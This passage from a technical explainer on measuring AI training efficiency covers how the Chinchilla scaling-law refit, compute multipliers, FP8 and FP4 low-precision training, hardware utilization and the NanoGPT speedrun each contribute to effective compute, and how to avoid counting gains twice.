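The same choices explain why the two studies relate loss to computation differently. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss with no floor and got an exponent of 0.057, while the Chinchilla law implies 0.155 to 0.178 for the reducible loss. When Pearce and Song fitted a curve with no floor to their artificial data, they got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069. So exponents that differ by a factor of three can describe nearly the same runs.

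### The refit of the Chinchilla law

The 2022 study also contained a smaller disagreement, between the three methods Hoffmann and colleagues used to estimate the best split. Two methods compared training runs directly and gave exponents near 0.5. The third calculated the exponent from the constants of the fitted scaling law, as a = β/(α + β), and gave 0.454. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law and got 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018, which agrees with the direct methods.

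The difference matters because small changes in the exponent add up over many orders of magnitude. At Chinchilla's scale, the 2022 constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used. The 2022 study also gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. The fitting procedure, which stopped too early in the original fit, also stopped too early each time the team refitted the formula to estimate its uncertainty.

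Later work supports equal growth as a rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original method and data in several ways and found that the guidance held. The exponent varies somewhat between datasets, and measurements on the same dataset can also differ. On OpenWebText2, the Chinese developer DeepSeek measured 0.578, while Porian and colleagues found 0.52 and suspect that DeepSeek's larger runs repeated some of the text.

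### The mistake as a compute multiplier

Gundlach and colleagues converted the switch from the 2020 rule to the 2022 one into a multiplier. They took the 2022 law as the true relation between loss, size and data, using its rounded constants. For each budget C, they calculated the loss of a model with the size and data that the 2020 rule prescribes, then found the smallest budget that reaches the same loss with the best split. The ratio of the two budgets is

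**M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,737.9/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512**

The terms in parentheses add up to the reducible loss under the 2020 rule. The first is the loss from limited model size, and the second is the loss from limited data. At 10²³ FLOP the rule gives about 222 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, so the size term is 0.056, the data term is 0.371 and the reducible loss is 0.427. A well-proportioned model reaches that loss with about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, so the multiplier is 7.3×. The table repeats the calculation at other budgets, and also with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants in place of the 2022 ones.

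| Budget (FLOP) | Parameters, 2020 rule | Tokens, 2020 rule | M, 2022 constants | M, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion | 43 billion | 3.7× | 2.4× |
| 10²³ | 222 billion | 75 billion | 7.3× | 3.9× |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, within the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied, the multiplier is almost exactly 1. It rises at larger budgets because the 2020 rule adds data so slowly that the data term barely shrinks. The middle row uses the 2023 budget from Gundlach and colleagues' account of total progress.

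They also give a shortcut for budgets of roughly 10²³ FLOP and above, M(C) = 6.13 × 10⁻¹² × C^0.508. At 10²³ FLOP it gives only 3.0×, less than half the result of the full formula. The shortcut drops the size term, which is 13 percent of the reducible loss at that budget. Because the formula raises the sum to the power of 6.5, this omission lowers the multiplier by a factor of 2.5. The full formula is therefore the better choice for quoting a figure for this correction.

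The full formula is also uncertain. The refitted constants nearly halve the multiplier at 10²³ FLOP, and they fit the reconstructed data better. But both sets of constants may understate how much the 2020 rule hurts at that budget, where it allows only 0.34 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their fit because the runs' losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of other models with similar budgets. The standard formula fits such runs badly. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way the 2020 law links size and data. On one large set of runs, its error was about a third of the standard formula's when predicting beyond the fitted range of model sizes, which suggests that the standard formula misses something about how size and data interact.

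The multiplier is also calculated as if developers had followed the 2020 rule exactly. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which rule the developers of many historical models followed. If a developer used 10²³ FLOP to train a model with about 129 billion parameters on the same number of tokens, the multiplier would be about 3.7× with the 2022 constants, half the 7.3× in the table.

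### Does the correction count as algorithmic progress?

Correcting the split between model size and training data counts as a gain in effective compute under the usual definition. A compute multiplier measures how much less compute a new method needs, whatever the reason, and Gundlach and colleagues explicitly include this split in what they call a training algorithm. Developers who switched from the 2020 Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla one got better models from the same chips. An account of why models improved between 2020 and 2023 would be incomplete without that gain.

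The argument against counting the correction as a gain in effective compute is that nobody invented a better method. Training a smaller model on more text was possible in 2020, and a larger or better-tuned set of experiments would have shown its value. The 2020 rule is in this sense a badly tuned baseline, like the AdamW settings that researchers copied from the GPT-3 paper. A developer who had ignored the rule and always divided compute well between model size and training text gained nothing from the correction.

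A history of effective compute can reasonably count the gain, but only for models whose developers followed the 2020 rule. Counting it in a forecast is misleading, because a developer can correct how it splits the budget only once, while M(C) keeps rising with the budget. An index with the 2020 rule as its baseline would therefore show efficiency improving every year even if training methods did not change.

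In either case, the gain should not be credited to schedules or optimizers. An unsuitable warmup and poorly tuned settings in small experiments helped produce the mistaken Kaplan rule, but large models that followed it could have had good schedules and still wasted computation. Training smaller models on more text fixed this, so an estimate of what schedules contribute should exclude this gain and count only gains measured with model size and data held fixed.

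## What lower numerical precision is worth

Lower precision is worth the time it saves on each training step, minus the time spent on extra training to make up for coarser rounding. In published FP8 runs, the speedup over 16-bit training is usually between 1.1× and 1.4×. FP4 is faster, but it isn't clear how much of its speedup remains after accounting for the loss of accuracy.

### Where fewer bits help

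The usual 16-bit baseline is BF16, which covers the same range of magnitudes as FP32 but keeps only two or three significant digits. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports that Blackwell chips multiply matrices at up to twice their BF16 speed in 8-bit formats and four times their BF16 speed in 4-bit formats, or six times on the newer GB300 version. Lower-precision values also take less memory, so a chip can handle a larger batch or store intermediate results that it would otherwise recompute. They could also shorten transfers between chips, but NVIDIA's FP4 recipe still uses BF16 or FP32 for these and leaves communication to future work.

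Training requires more bits for sums than for products. Near 1, neighboring BF16 values are about 0.008 apart, so adding an update of 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. A thousand such updates should double the weight but would leave it unchanged. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the weights in FP32, together with the accumulated gradients and the optimizer's running averages. For each matrix multiplication, the chip rounds a temporary copy of the weights to lower precision and adds up the products in higher precision. NVIDIA also keeps the embeddings, the output layer, normalization and the multiplications inside attention in BF16 or FP32.

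In the MXFP4 and NVFP4 formats, a 4-bit value can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. To cover a useful range, the chip divides each small block of values by a shared scale, so one outlier can make the small values in its block round to 0. If the largest value in a block is 12, for example, the scale is 2, and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.2 and rounds to 0. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 values and scales that are powers of two, while NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and a finer scale. A block maximum of 10 comes back as about 10 in NVFP4, but as 8 or 12 in MXFP4 when the scale rounds up to 2.

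FP4 recipes add two more protections. Stochastic rounding turns a gradient value of 2.25 into 2 three times out of four and into 3 the rest of the time, so the average is right and errors don't build up in one direction. A Hadamard transform mixes neighboring values by adding and subtracting them, which spreads an outlier over its block. The chip applies the transform to both inputs of a multiplication, so the result would be unchanged in exact arithmetic.

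### Calculating the net multiplier

1. Measure the time per training step in BF16 and in the narrower format, with the same model, batch and chips and equally well-optimized software.
2. Train both versions on the same number of tokens, including the final decay of the learning rate, and compare their losses on the same held-out text.
3. Find how much more computation the low-precision version needs to match the baseline's loss, either by training it for longer or by using a scaling law.
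4. Divide the speedup by that factor.

If matrix multiplication takes a fraction f of the step's time and becomes s times as fast, the whole step becomes 1/(1 − f + f/s) times as fast. Suppose matrix multiplication takes 70 percent of the time and FP8 doubles its speed. The step then takes 30 + 35 = 65 percent as long, a speedup of 1.54×. If rounding raises the reducible loss by 0.5 percent, recovering that loss takes 1.005^(1/0.093), or about 1.06, times as much compute, using Gundlach and colleagues' exponent of 0.093. The net multiplier is about 1.46×.

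Papers usually report the gap as a percentage of the total loss, which makes it look smaller than it is. At the loss predicted for Chinchilla, 0.5 percent of the total is about 6 percent of the reducible loss. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law, closing a gap of that size takes about 1.4× the computation, which would reduce the net multiplier in this example to about 1.1×.

### Low precision as a smaller model

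In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model trained with fewer bits behaves like a smaller model trained at full precision. They kept the standard scaling law but replaced the number of parameters N with an effective number:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

P_w, P_a and P_kv are the numbers of bits used for the weights, the activations (the intermediate results that pass through the network) and the stored vectors that attention reads from earlier tokens. Each γ is a fitted constant that reflects how many bits that part of the model needs. As the number of bits increases, each factor approaches 1 and the effective size approaches the real size. The factors are multiplied because the effects of the three kinds of rounding seem to be independent. Constants fitted to runs with only one part in low precision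 predicted the loss about as well as constants fitted to runs with several parts in low precision.

Kumar and colleagues fitted the law to 465 training runs, with models of 30 million to 220 million parameters, 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens and precisions from 3 bits to BF16. The largest run used about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. They then tested the law's predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They simulated the rounding on ordinary hardware, mostly used integers instead of floating-point formats, and rounded only the forward pass.

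The law also gives a best precision. Kumar and colleagues assume that training takes computing resources proportional to N × D × P, where P is the number of bits for all three parts. If g(P) is the share of the parameters that remains effective, a developer who wants an effective size M must build a model of size M/g(P), which takes resources proportional to M × D × P/g(P). The best precision is therefore the one that minimizes P/g(P), whatever the model size, dataset or budget. The table uses the published constants, including small offsets that the formula above omits.

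| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Cost relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 83% | 0.60 |
| 7 | 74% | 0.59 |
| 6 | 61% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 19% | 1.30 |

The best precision is therefore 7 to 8 bits, with a net multiplier of about 1.7×, while 4 bits would be worse than 16. These figures assume that halving the bits doubles the speed of the whole run, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that real gains are usually smaller. They also found that floating-point formats lose less than integers at 4 bits, so the last row understates the multiplier for FP4.

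If the model size is fixed in advance, however, as when a company trains a small model on a lot of text so that it will be cheap to run, the best precision rises with the logarithm of the training budget. More data shrinks the data term of the loss but not the size term, which is the one that lower precision increases.

Kumar and colleagues' claim that longer training makes models harder to quantize, or round to fewer bits, concerns rounding the weights after training, which companies do to make a finished model cheaper to run. They found that this raises the loss by

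δ = C × (D^0.51/N^0.34) × e^(−P_post/0.59)

where C is a constant and P_post is the number of bits after rounding. Ten times as much training data makes the damage 3.2 times larger, while ten times as many parameters makes it 2.2 times smaller. Past some amount of data, further training makes the rounded model worse. They suggest that a longer-trained model packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. At 8 bits the harmful amount of data is unrealistically large, but the effect becomes important at around 5 bits for models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per parameter. Models trained in low precision suffered less from later rounding, because they had already adapted to it.

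### Later tests of the law

Other papers also use the idea of an effective size. *QuEST* (2025) fits a separate multiplier on N for each precision from 1 to 4 bits, using models of up to 800 million parameters. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) applies Kumar and colleagues' formula to models with only their weights in low precision. Tests in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) support the claim that the separate effects multiply.

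Developers use floating-point formats for pretraining, and Sun et al. (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Floating–Point Quantization Training*, found that the law fitted these formats poorly and added further constants. In their experiments, too much data could make a model worse even when it trained in low precision from the start, whereas in Kumar and colleagues' formula more data always lowers the loss before any later rounding. Sun et al. also found that the best precision rises with the computing budget, though they expect it to stay between 4 and 8 bits over a wide range of budgets.

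Another objection to Kumar and colleagues' formula is that it changes only the size term, so the damage from low-precision training can't depend on the amount of data. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) instead adds a separate term for the loss gap, which depends on model size, data and the number of values that share a scale. Kumar and colleagues' comparison doesn't rule out a dependence on data. They chose the simpler formula, which explained 82 percent of the variation in loss on held-out runs, while a version with both effective parameters and effective data explained 84 percent.

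A dependence on data also makes sense for complete low-precision training, which rounds the backward pass too. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work on the Quartet recipe that linked forward-pass errors to parameter efficiency and backward-pass bias to data efficiency. Volkova and colleagues use the same two factors to compare optimizers. Kumar and colleagues rounded only the forward pass, so their experiments could not show the effect of backward-pass bias on data efficiency.

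Separate evidence supports the claim about longer training. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) describes a study by Ouyang and colleagues, who found that fully trained models lost much more from low-bit rounding than larger or less-trained ones.

The optimizer can also affect how much accuracy is lost at low precision. In *Beyond Outliers* (2025), the ranking of optimizers changed at almost every model size when training moved to 4 bits, and Shampoo lost the least accuracy. A multiplier measured for Muon in BF16 may therefore not hold in an FP4 run.

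### Training results in FP8

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known model trained in FP8, but other teams have published direct speed comparisons with BF16. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025), by members of the team behind the open Swiss language model Apertus, tests architectures that stay stable when attention also runs in FP8. *Apertus* (2025) describes switching that model to FP8 partway through its main run. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) covers Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) tests Qwen2.5 models, and *LoongForge-Embodied* (2026) gives timings for a model that controls robots.

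The last column of the table shows what share of the BF16 step would have to run twice as fast to produce the measured speedup, if converting between formats took no time.

| Source | Model | Speedup over BF16 | Implied share of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* | 8 billion parameters | 1.36–1.40× | 52–57% |
| *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* | 1.5 billion parameters | 1.15–1.18× | 26–31% |
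| *Apertus* | main training run | 1.26× | 42% |
| *Every Activation Boosted* | 1 trillion parameters | 1.15× | 26% |
| *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe* | 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | 1.04–1.19× | 8–32% |
| *LoongForge-Embodied* | robot control | 1.13× | 24% |

These speedups are all below the 1.54× in the worked example, so 70 percent looks optimistic for the share of the step that benefits. In the robotics measurements, individual matrix multiplications ran 1.8 to 2.0 times as fast in FP8, but training as a whole was only 13 percent faster. The share that benefits tends to grow with model size because larger matrices take up more of each step. The Ling-1T figure is an exception, and it also includes some software improvements that the developers made at the same time.

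None of these teams sells the chips, so their figures are independent of the hardware vendor, although most were testing their own recipes. Accuracy is harder to compare. The Qwen2.5 models scored about the same in FP8 as in BF16 on math and coding tests. Apertus had trained on about 8 trillion tokens when its developers switched to FP8, and the loss immediately rose by about 0.01. Training was stable for another 300 billion tokens, then the loss rose much further and they went back to the earlier format. If Apertus's loss was near 2 and the first rise had lasted, recovering from it would have taken about 1.4× the computation, as worked out above, which would cancel a 1.26× speedup.

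### Training results in FP4

In the longest published FP4 run, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, in NVFP4 and again in FP8. The model combines attention with Mamba layers, which process text by updating a running summary. The NVFP4 version's validation loss stayed within 1 percent of the FP8 version's until the learning rate began to fall, and the gap then grew to slightly over 1.5 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 version scored 62.58 and the FP8 version 62.62. On coding tests, the NVFP4 version averaged 56.7 and the FP8 version 59.5.

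Similar benchmark scores are weak evidence that the loss gap is harmless. When Agrusa and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, trained the same NVFP4 recipe three times, its average coding score varied by about 6 percent between runs. Noise that large could explain the drop in coding, but it could also hide a real loss of quality that would take a good deal of computation to make up.

NVIDIA compared FP4 formats by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. The final loss was about 1.5 percent above BF16's in NVFP4 and 2.5 percent above it in MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36 percent more tokens to match NVFP4. If closing each percentage point takes about the same proportional increase in tokens, NVFP4 would need around 1.6× as many tokens to match BF16. Using a larger model might close the gap with less compute, since this one had already trained on 125 tokens per parameter. Kumar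 and colleagues' law also implies that a developer using low precision should increase the number of parameters before the amount of data.

Agrusa and colleagues combined the best parts of several recipes and reduced the gap to just under 1.2 percent on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.81 percent on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. They trained each model on 1 trillion tokens. They had to keep the last 15 percent of the layers in BF16, because the 8-billion-parameter model became unstable after 300 billion tokens when every layer used NVFP4. The ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests can pick the wrong one.

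Those BF16 layers limit the speedup. In the earlier example, matrix multiplication takes 70 percent of the step. Running 85 percent of that work in FP4 at four times the speed makes the step 1.81× as fast, compared with 1.54× for FP8. If closing a 1.2 percent gap takes about 1.45× as many tokens, the net multiplier is about 1.25×, lower than the 1.46× calculated for FP8 with its small assumed loss. NVIDIA suggests switching to BF16 while the learning rate falls, which narrows the gap. If that phase covers the last 20 percent of training, the overall speedup in the example drops to about 1.56×.

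NVIDIA's report focuses on accuracy and gives peak speeds instead of measured training times. Hu (2026), who states no company affiliation, measured both speed and loss for the same recipes in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*. He trained 8-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 160 billion tokens and timed each recipe on NVIDIA's GB200 chips. The table converts his loss gaps into compute using an exponent of 0.05 on the total loss, the typical value given earlier.

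| Recipe | Speedup over BF16 | Training-loss gap | Net multiplier | Validation-loss gap | Net multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, NVIDIA's software | 1.47× | 1.34% | 1.13× | 0.42% | 1.35× |
| The same, last four blocks in BF16 | 1.44× | 0.87% | 1.21× | 0.30% | 1.36× |
| MXFP4 with Hadamard transform | 1.98× | 2.11% | 1.30× | −0.30% | 2.10× |
| MXFP4 without the transform | 2.01× | 6.53% | 0.57× | 6.70% | 0.55× |

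Speed alone is a poor measure. The recipe in the last row is the fastest, yet BF16 would reach the same loss in a little over half the time. In the row above, the net multiplier depends on which loss is used, because the model did worse than BF16 on its training text and slightly better on the validation text. Neither figure is reliable, because Hu ran each recipe once and the training loss comes from a single batch.

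The results probably overstate the benefit of FP4. Hu kept the learning rate constant after warmup, but in NVIDIA's and Agrusa and colleagues' runs the gap widened as the rate fell, so completed runs might show larger gaps. The MXFP4 recipes also used hand-written code, while the BF16 baseline did not. For NVFP4, Hu's code was 18 percent faster than NVIDIA's library, partly because it divided the batch differently. If similar work made BF16 18 percent faster, the 1.98× speedup for MXFP4 would fall to about 1.7×, and its net multiplier from training loss would fall to about 1.1×.

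## Separating faster hardware use from fewer operations

The formula C = 6ND does not count gains that only make chips work faster, such as those from lower precision, better attention code or quicker communication between chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training operations needed for a given capability. By that definition, code that halves the time of a run without reducing its operations is not software progress.

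### Equal operations, different cost

Schwartz trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on progressively faster machines and software. His laptop processed 650 tokens per second, and a machine with eight H100 chips processed 3 million. Training on 10 billion tokens would take 178 days on the laptop and 56 minutes on the H100s. The model has 124 million parameters, so both runs would need the same 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

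Better hardware explains much of that gap, but software can also change the cost of training on a single chip. In NVIDIA's *MegatronLM*, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained at 39 teraFLOP (3.9 × 10¹³ operations) per second on one V100 chip. NVIDIA's *MegatronLM's Supercharged V1.0* describes later software that raised this speed by 60 percent. The same number of operations that took 100 days with the old software would take about 63 days with the new software.

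Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), notes that FlashAttention made some training setups three times as fast and helped others less. As with FP8, the gain depends on how much of the training step gets faster.

A method can also cut operations without saving any time. Suppose a new architecture needs 20 percent fewer operations to reach the same loss, but its irregular memory access lowers utilization from 50 to 40 percent. The compute multiplier is 1.25×, but the run takes as long as before. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of methods for faster training, shows experimentally why researchers need to consider hardware bottlenecks to get a speedup in practice.

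### Calculating utilization

To calculate a run's utilization, as defined earlier, an outsider needs the number of operations, the number of chips, their peak speed and the training time.

According to *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP on 10,000 V100s over 14.8 days. The V100's peak is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in FP16, so the cluster could have done 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, and utilization was about 20 percent. Utilization can also be calculated from throughput. Schwartz's 3 million tokens per second take 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 28 percent of the FP16 peak of eight H100s.

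*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on Byrnes's post, collects published figures for larger systems. The commenter wrote most of it with an AI model, so the figures are second-hand, although the first matches NVIDIA's own report.

| System | Year | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (NVIDIA) | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
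| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 2024 | 16,000 H100 | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | 32,000 H100 | 39%, BF16-equivalent |

The "BF16-equivalent" in the last row matters because a chip has a different peak speed in each format. Epoch AI lists the H100 at 67 teraFLOP per second in FP32 and 990 in FP16, and its peak in 8-bit formats is about 1,980. A run that sustains 400 teraFLOP per second per chip therefore has 40 percent utilization against the FP16 peak and 20 percent against the FP8 peak. Llama 4's 39 percent utilization would be just under 20 percent if Meta had measured it against the FP8 peak.

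Utilization can fall when a run gets faster, because lower precision can raise the peak it is measured against. Apertus trained 1.26× as fast after its developers switched from BF16 to FP8. If its utilization had been 40 percent in BF16, it would have risen to 50 percent of the BF16 peak but fallen to 25 percent of the FP8 peak, which is twice as high.

Estimates of progress in operations and in chip-hours differ because of utilization and number formats. According to *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, the operations needed to match GPT-3 have fallen about 170× since 2020, and the FP16-equivalent chip-hours have fallen 414×. The gap comes from an assumed 2.5× improvement in hardware efficiency, which is a plausible guess by someone who doesn't train models professionally. Raising utilization from GPT-3's 20 percent to 40 percent gives 2×, and a 1.26× speedup from FP8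 would bring the total to 2.5×.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as fast as possible on eight H100s. The starting point was Andrej Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes. By March 2026, after 77 records, the time had fallen to 85.56 seconds, a 31× speedup (METR, 2026). Because the hardware, text and target stay fixed and every record comes with its code, anyone can compare the fall in training time with the fall in operations.

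In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach had AI models estimate the tokens and operations that each record used, and found that operations fell almost as fast as training time. Improvements that didn't reduce operations contributed only about 1.1× from 2024 to 2026. If that holds for the whole 31× speedup, operations fell by about 28×.

The 1.1× is a net figure, and some of the individual gains were probably larger. METR credits a switch to FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing efficient attention code, with a 30 percent speedup, and Byrnes mentions a 9 percent gain from upgrading PyTorch. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* also lists an output layer in FP8 and a more efficient way of exchanging gradients between chips. The first two gains alone multiply to about 1.4×, so either the FlexAttention change also cut operations or other records made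 each operation slower on average. For example, the contest's third record introduced Muon, whose updates add time to each step.

Fixed overheads also take up a larger share of shorter runs. Contest times include data loading and the warm-up of the chip's software. Five seconds of overhead would be 0.2 percent of a 45-minute run but 6 percent of an 86-second one. Gundlach expects overhead to matter more as times shrink and recommends measuring operations directly.

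The estimate is also small enough for measurement error to matter. METR's rerun of the March 2026 record took slightly longer than the official time, which METR considers normal given noise and hardware differences. Gundlach found a wider gap between time and operations in the contest's second track, which uses a model of about 350 million parameters, though the first record there has no operation count.

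The contest can't show much about large clusters, because eight chips in one machine communicate quickly, while a developer with 16,000 chips has to keep them all busy across a much slower network.

### GPT-2's cost in 2019 and 2024

Karpathy's starting code already included FlashAttention and other optimizations, so larger gains in speed may have come before 2024. Gundlach looked for them by comparing the cost of training the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019 and 2024. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate of about $43,000 for 2019, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour. Gundlach gives a range of $43,000 to $50,000. Karpathy reproduced the model in 2024 for $672.

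Gundlach divides the 2019 cost by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer operations. Starting from $50,000, that leaves about $1,670, or 2.5 times what Karpathy paid. Starting from $43,000, it leaves about $1,430, or 2.1 times what he paid. Gundlach reports a factor of roughly 2.25 for everything that made the chips more productive over those five years.

The estimate is very uncertain. OpenAI never published how many passes over the data it used to train GPT-2. Gundlach assumed 10, partly because it gave a sensible answer. He notes that 20 would push the leftover below 1, which he calls nonsensical. He says the prices and the number of passes could be off by a factor of four, so the leftover could be negligible or fairly large.

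The hardware figure is also a problem, because Gundlach uses 1,979 teraFLOP per second for the H100, which is its peak in 8-bit formats. If Karpathy's run used 16-bit arithmetic, the relevant peak is 989, and hardware became 5.5× cheaper per operation instead of 11×. That leaves 3.9× to 4.5× for software. This recalculation moves part of the gain from hardware to software without any change in the training run.

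Parker Whitfill, cited by METR, estimates a 707× speedup since 2019 on fixed hardware. Whitfill and Gundlach both find that the operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. That comes to 27× to 41× over seven years, so faster arithmetic accounts for the remaining factor of about 17× to 26×. This is far more than Gundlach's 2.25×, but Whitfill's figure includes the switch to BF16. An H100's peak speed is 15 times as high in FP16 as in FP32, so running 2019-style FP32 code on it leaves most of the chip's capacity unused and makes later software look much better. Gundlach's figure excludes the switch because the hardware comparison uses the BF16 speed of the TPU v3, which already supported the format in 2019.

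### Work that only keeps utilization from falling

Gundlach argues that companies invest heavily in faster code and communication, despite their small contribution to efficiency, mostly because they make larger training runs possible. Byrnes similarly argues that communication takes up more of each step as chips get faster and clusters larger, so engineers have to work hard to keep utilization from falling. An outsider who sees the same utilization every year would wrongly conclude that this work had achieved nothing.

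NVIDIA's Megatron results show utilization falling as chips are added. One V100 reached 30 percent of its peak, while 512 of them training a model with 8.3 billion parameters reached 15.1 petaFLOP (1.51 × 10¹⁶ operations) per second, or about 23 percent of peak, even with software written for that purpose. Yet the table of reported utilizations shows clusters of 6,000 to 32,000 chips at 38 to 55 percent. Without better engineering, utilization on those clusters would almost certainly have been much lower, although nobody has measured how much lower.

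Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and his argument rests more on reported utilizations than on experiments. Those figures support it reasonably well. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that utilization grows by 1.1× a year, which would amount to a 1.8-fold rise over six years, about the full width of the range in the table. Utilization has therefore risen slowly at best, while the number of chips in the largest runs grew by 1.7× a year.

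A forecaster estimating effective compute can easily count the engineers' work twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, and communication problems lower utilization from 60 to 40 percent. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60 percent, so the company does twice as many operations per day as before the expansion. Counting 2× for the chips and another 1.5× for the software wrongly gives 3×. Either the chips contributed 2× and utilization 1×, or the chips contributed 1.33× at the lower utilization and the engineers 1.5×. The first version is enough to calculate effective compute, and the second better shows what would have happened without the engineers.

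### Counting a number format once

Gains from lower precision are especially easy to count twice, because published trends in chip speed already include some of them. Epoch AI finds that FP16 on tensor cores, the circuits that modern chips use to multiply matrices, is on average 11 times as fast as ordinary FP32, and 8-bit integers (INT8) are 13 times as fast. It estimates that tensor cores and these formats account for about half of the overall improvement in chip performance since their introduction. Without them, by its estimate, raw operations per second grow by about 20 percent a year.

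Only part of the 11× gain comes from using fewer bits. Epoch AI finds that tensor cores are already about 6 times as fast as ordinary FP32 when they use TF32, a format that takes up 32 bits of memory but rounds more coarsely than FP32. Moving from TF32 to FP16 adds less than a factor of 2. The gain also depends on the chip. Epoch AI writes that the H100 is 59 times as fast in INT8 as in FP32, but the speeds in its table give about 30.

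Gains also depend on chips and software improving together. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) found that the best entry on a small image task needed FP16 circuits, software that supported low precision, and changes to the training method. IEEE Spectrum reported that Nvidia's H100 and Intel's Gaudi2 had hardware for mixed precision, but each company's engineers needed time to make use of it. So the gain from FP8 training on an H100 could reasonably be counted as either hardware or software progress.

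Byrnes would count it as hardware, since an outsider would see a company switch to chips with a higher peak speed. That is consistent, but it hides how much of the progress came from precision. The following rule keeps the two apart:

1. Record every chip's peak speed in FP16, and count growth in that figure as hardware.
2. Count as precision only the speedup that a narrower format gives on the same chip in a real run, with equally well-optimized software.
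3. Measure utilization as it would be in FP16, so that it leaves out the speedup from the narrower format.
4. Put any loss of accuracy from rounding into the compute multiplier.

The table applies the rule to an H100 that would reach 40 percent utilization in FP16 and gains 1.26× from FP8. It also shows two other valid ways of recording the same run and one that counts FP8 twice.

| Method | Peak (teraFLOP/s) | Utilization | Separate FP8 gain | Sustained speed (teraFLOP/s) |
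|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule above | 989 | 40% | 1.26× | 498 |
| FP16-equivalent utilization | 989 | 50.4% | none | 498 |
| FP8 peak | 1,979 | 25.2% | none | 498 |
| FP8 counted twice | 1,979 | 40% | 1.26× | 997 |

The same mistake can distort a comparison between chip generations. The A100, the H100's predecessor, has an FP16 peak of 312 teraFLOP per second. A developer who moves from A100s in FP16 to H100s in FP8 gains 3.2× from hardware and 1.26× from precision, or 4.0× in total if FP16 utilization stays the same. Comparing the A100's FP16 peak with the H100's FP8 peak gives 6.3×, and multiplying by a further 2 for "FP8 training" gives 12.7×.

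A forecaster can add a precision gain to a published trend only if the trend doesn't already include it. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reports that chip speed doubles every 2.3 years and lists the 10× gain from moving from FP32 to FP16 separately, so a forecaster can combine the two. Peak speed per chip in the largest training runs has grown 1.4× a year, but that trend can already include moves to narrower formats, so adding a precision gain may count the same improvement twice.

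## Combining several improvements without counting them twice

Developers often adopt a new optimizer, schedule, normalization layer and number format within a few years of each other. Multiplying the gains that researchers measured separately can overstate the combined gain. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the changes they tested, they got 21.7× over the LSTM, but they measured only 7.9× with all the changes together.

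### What the experiment switched on and off

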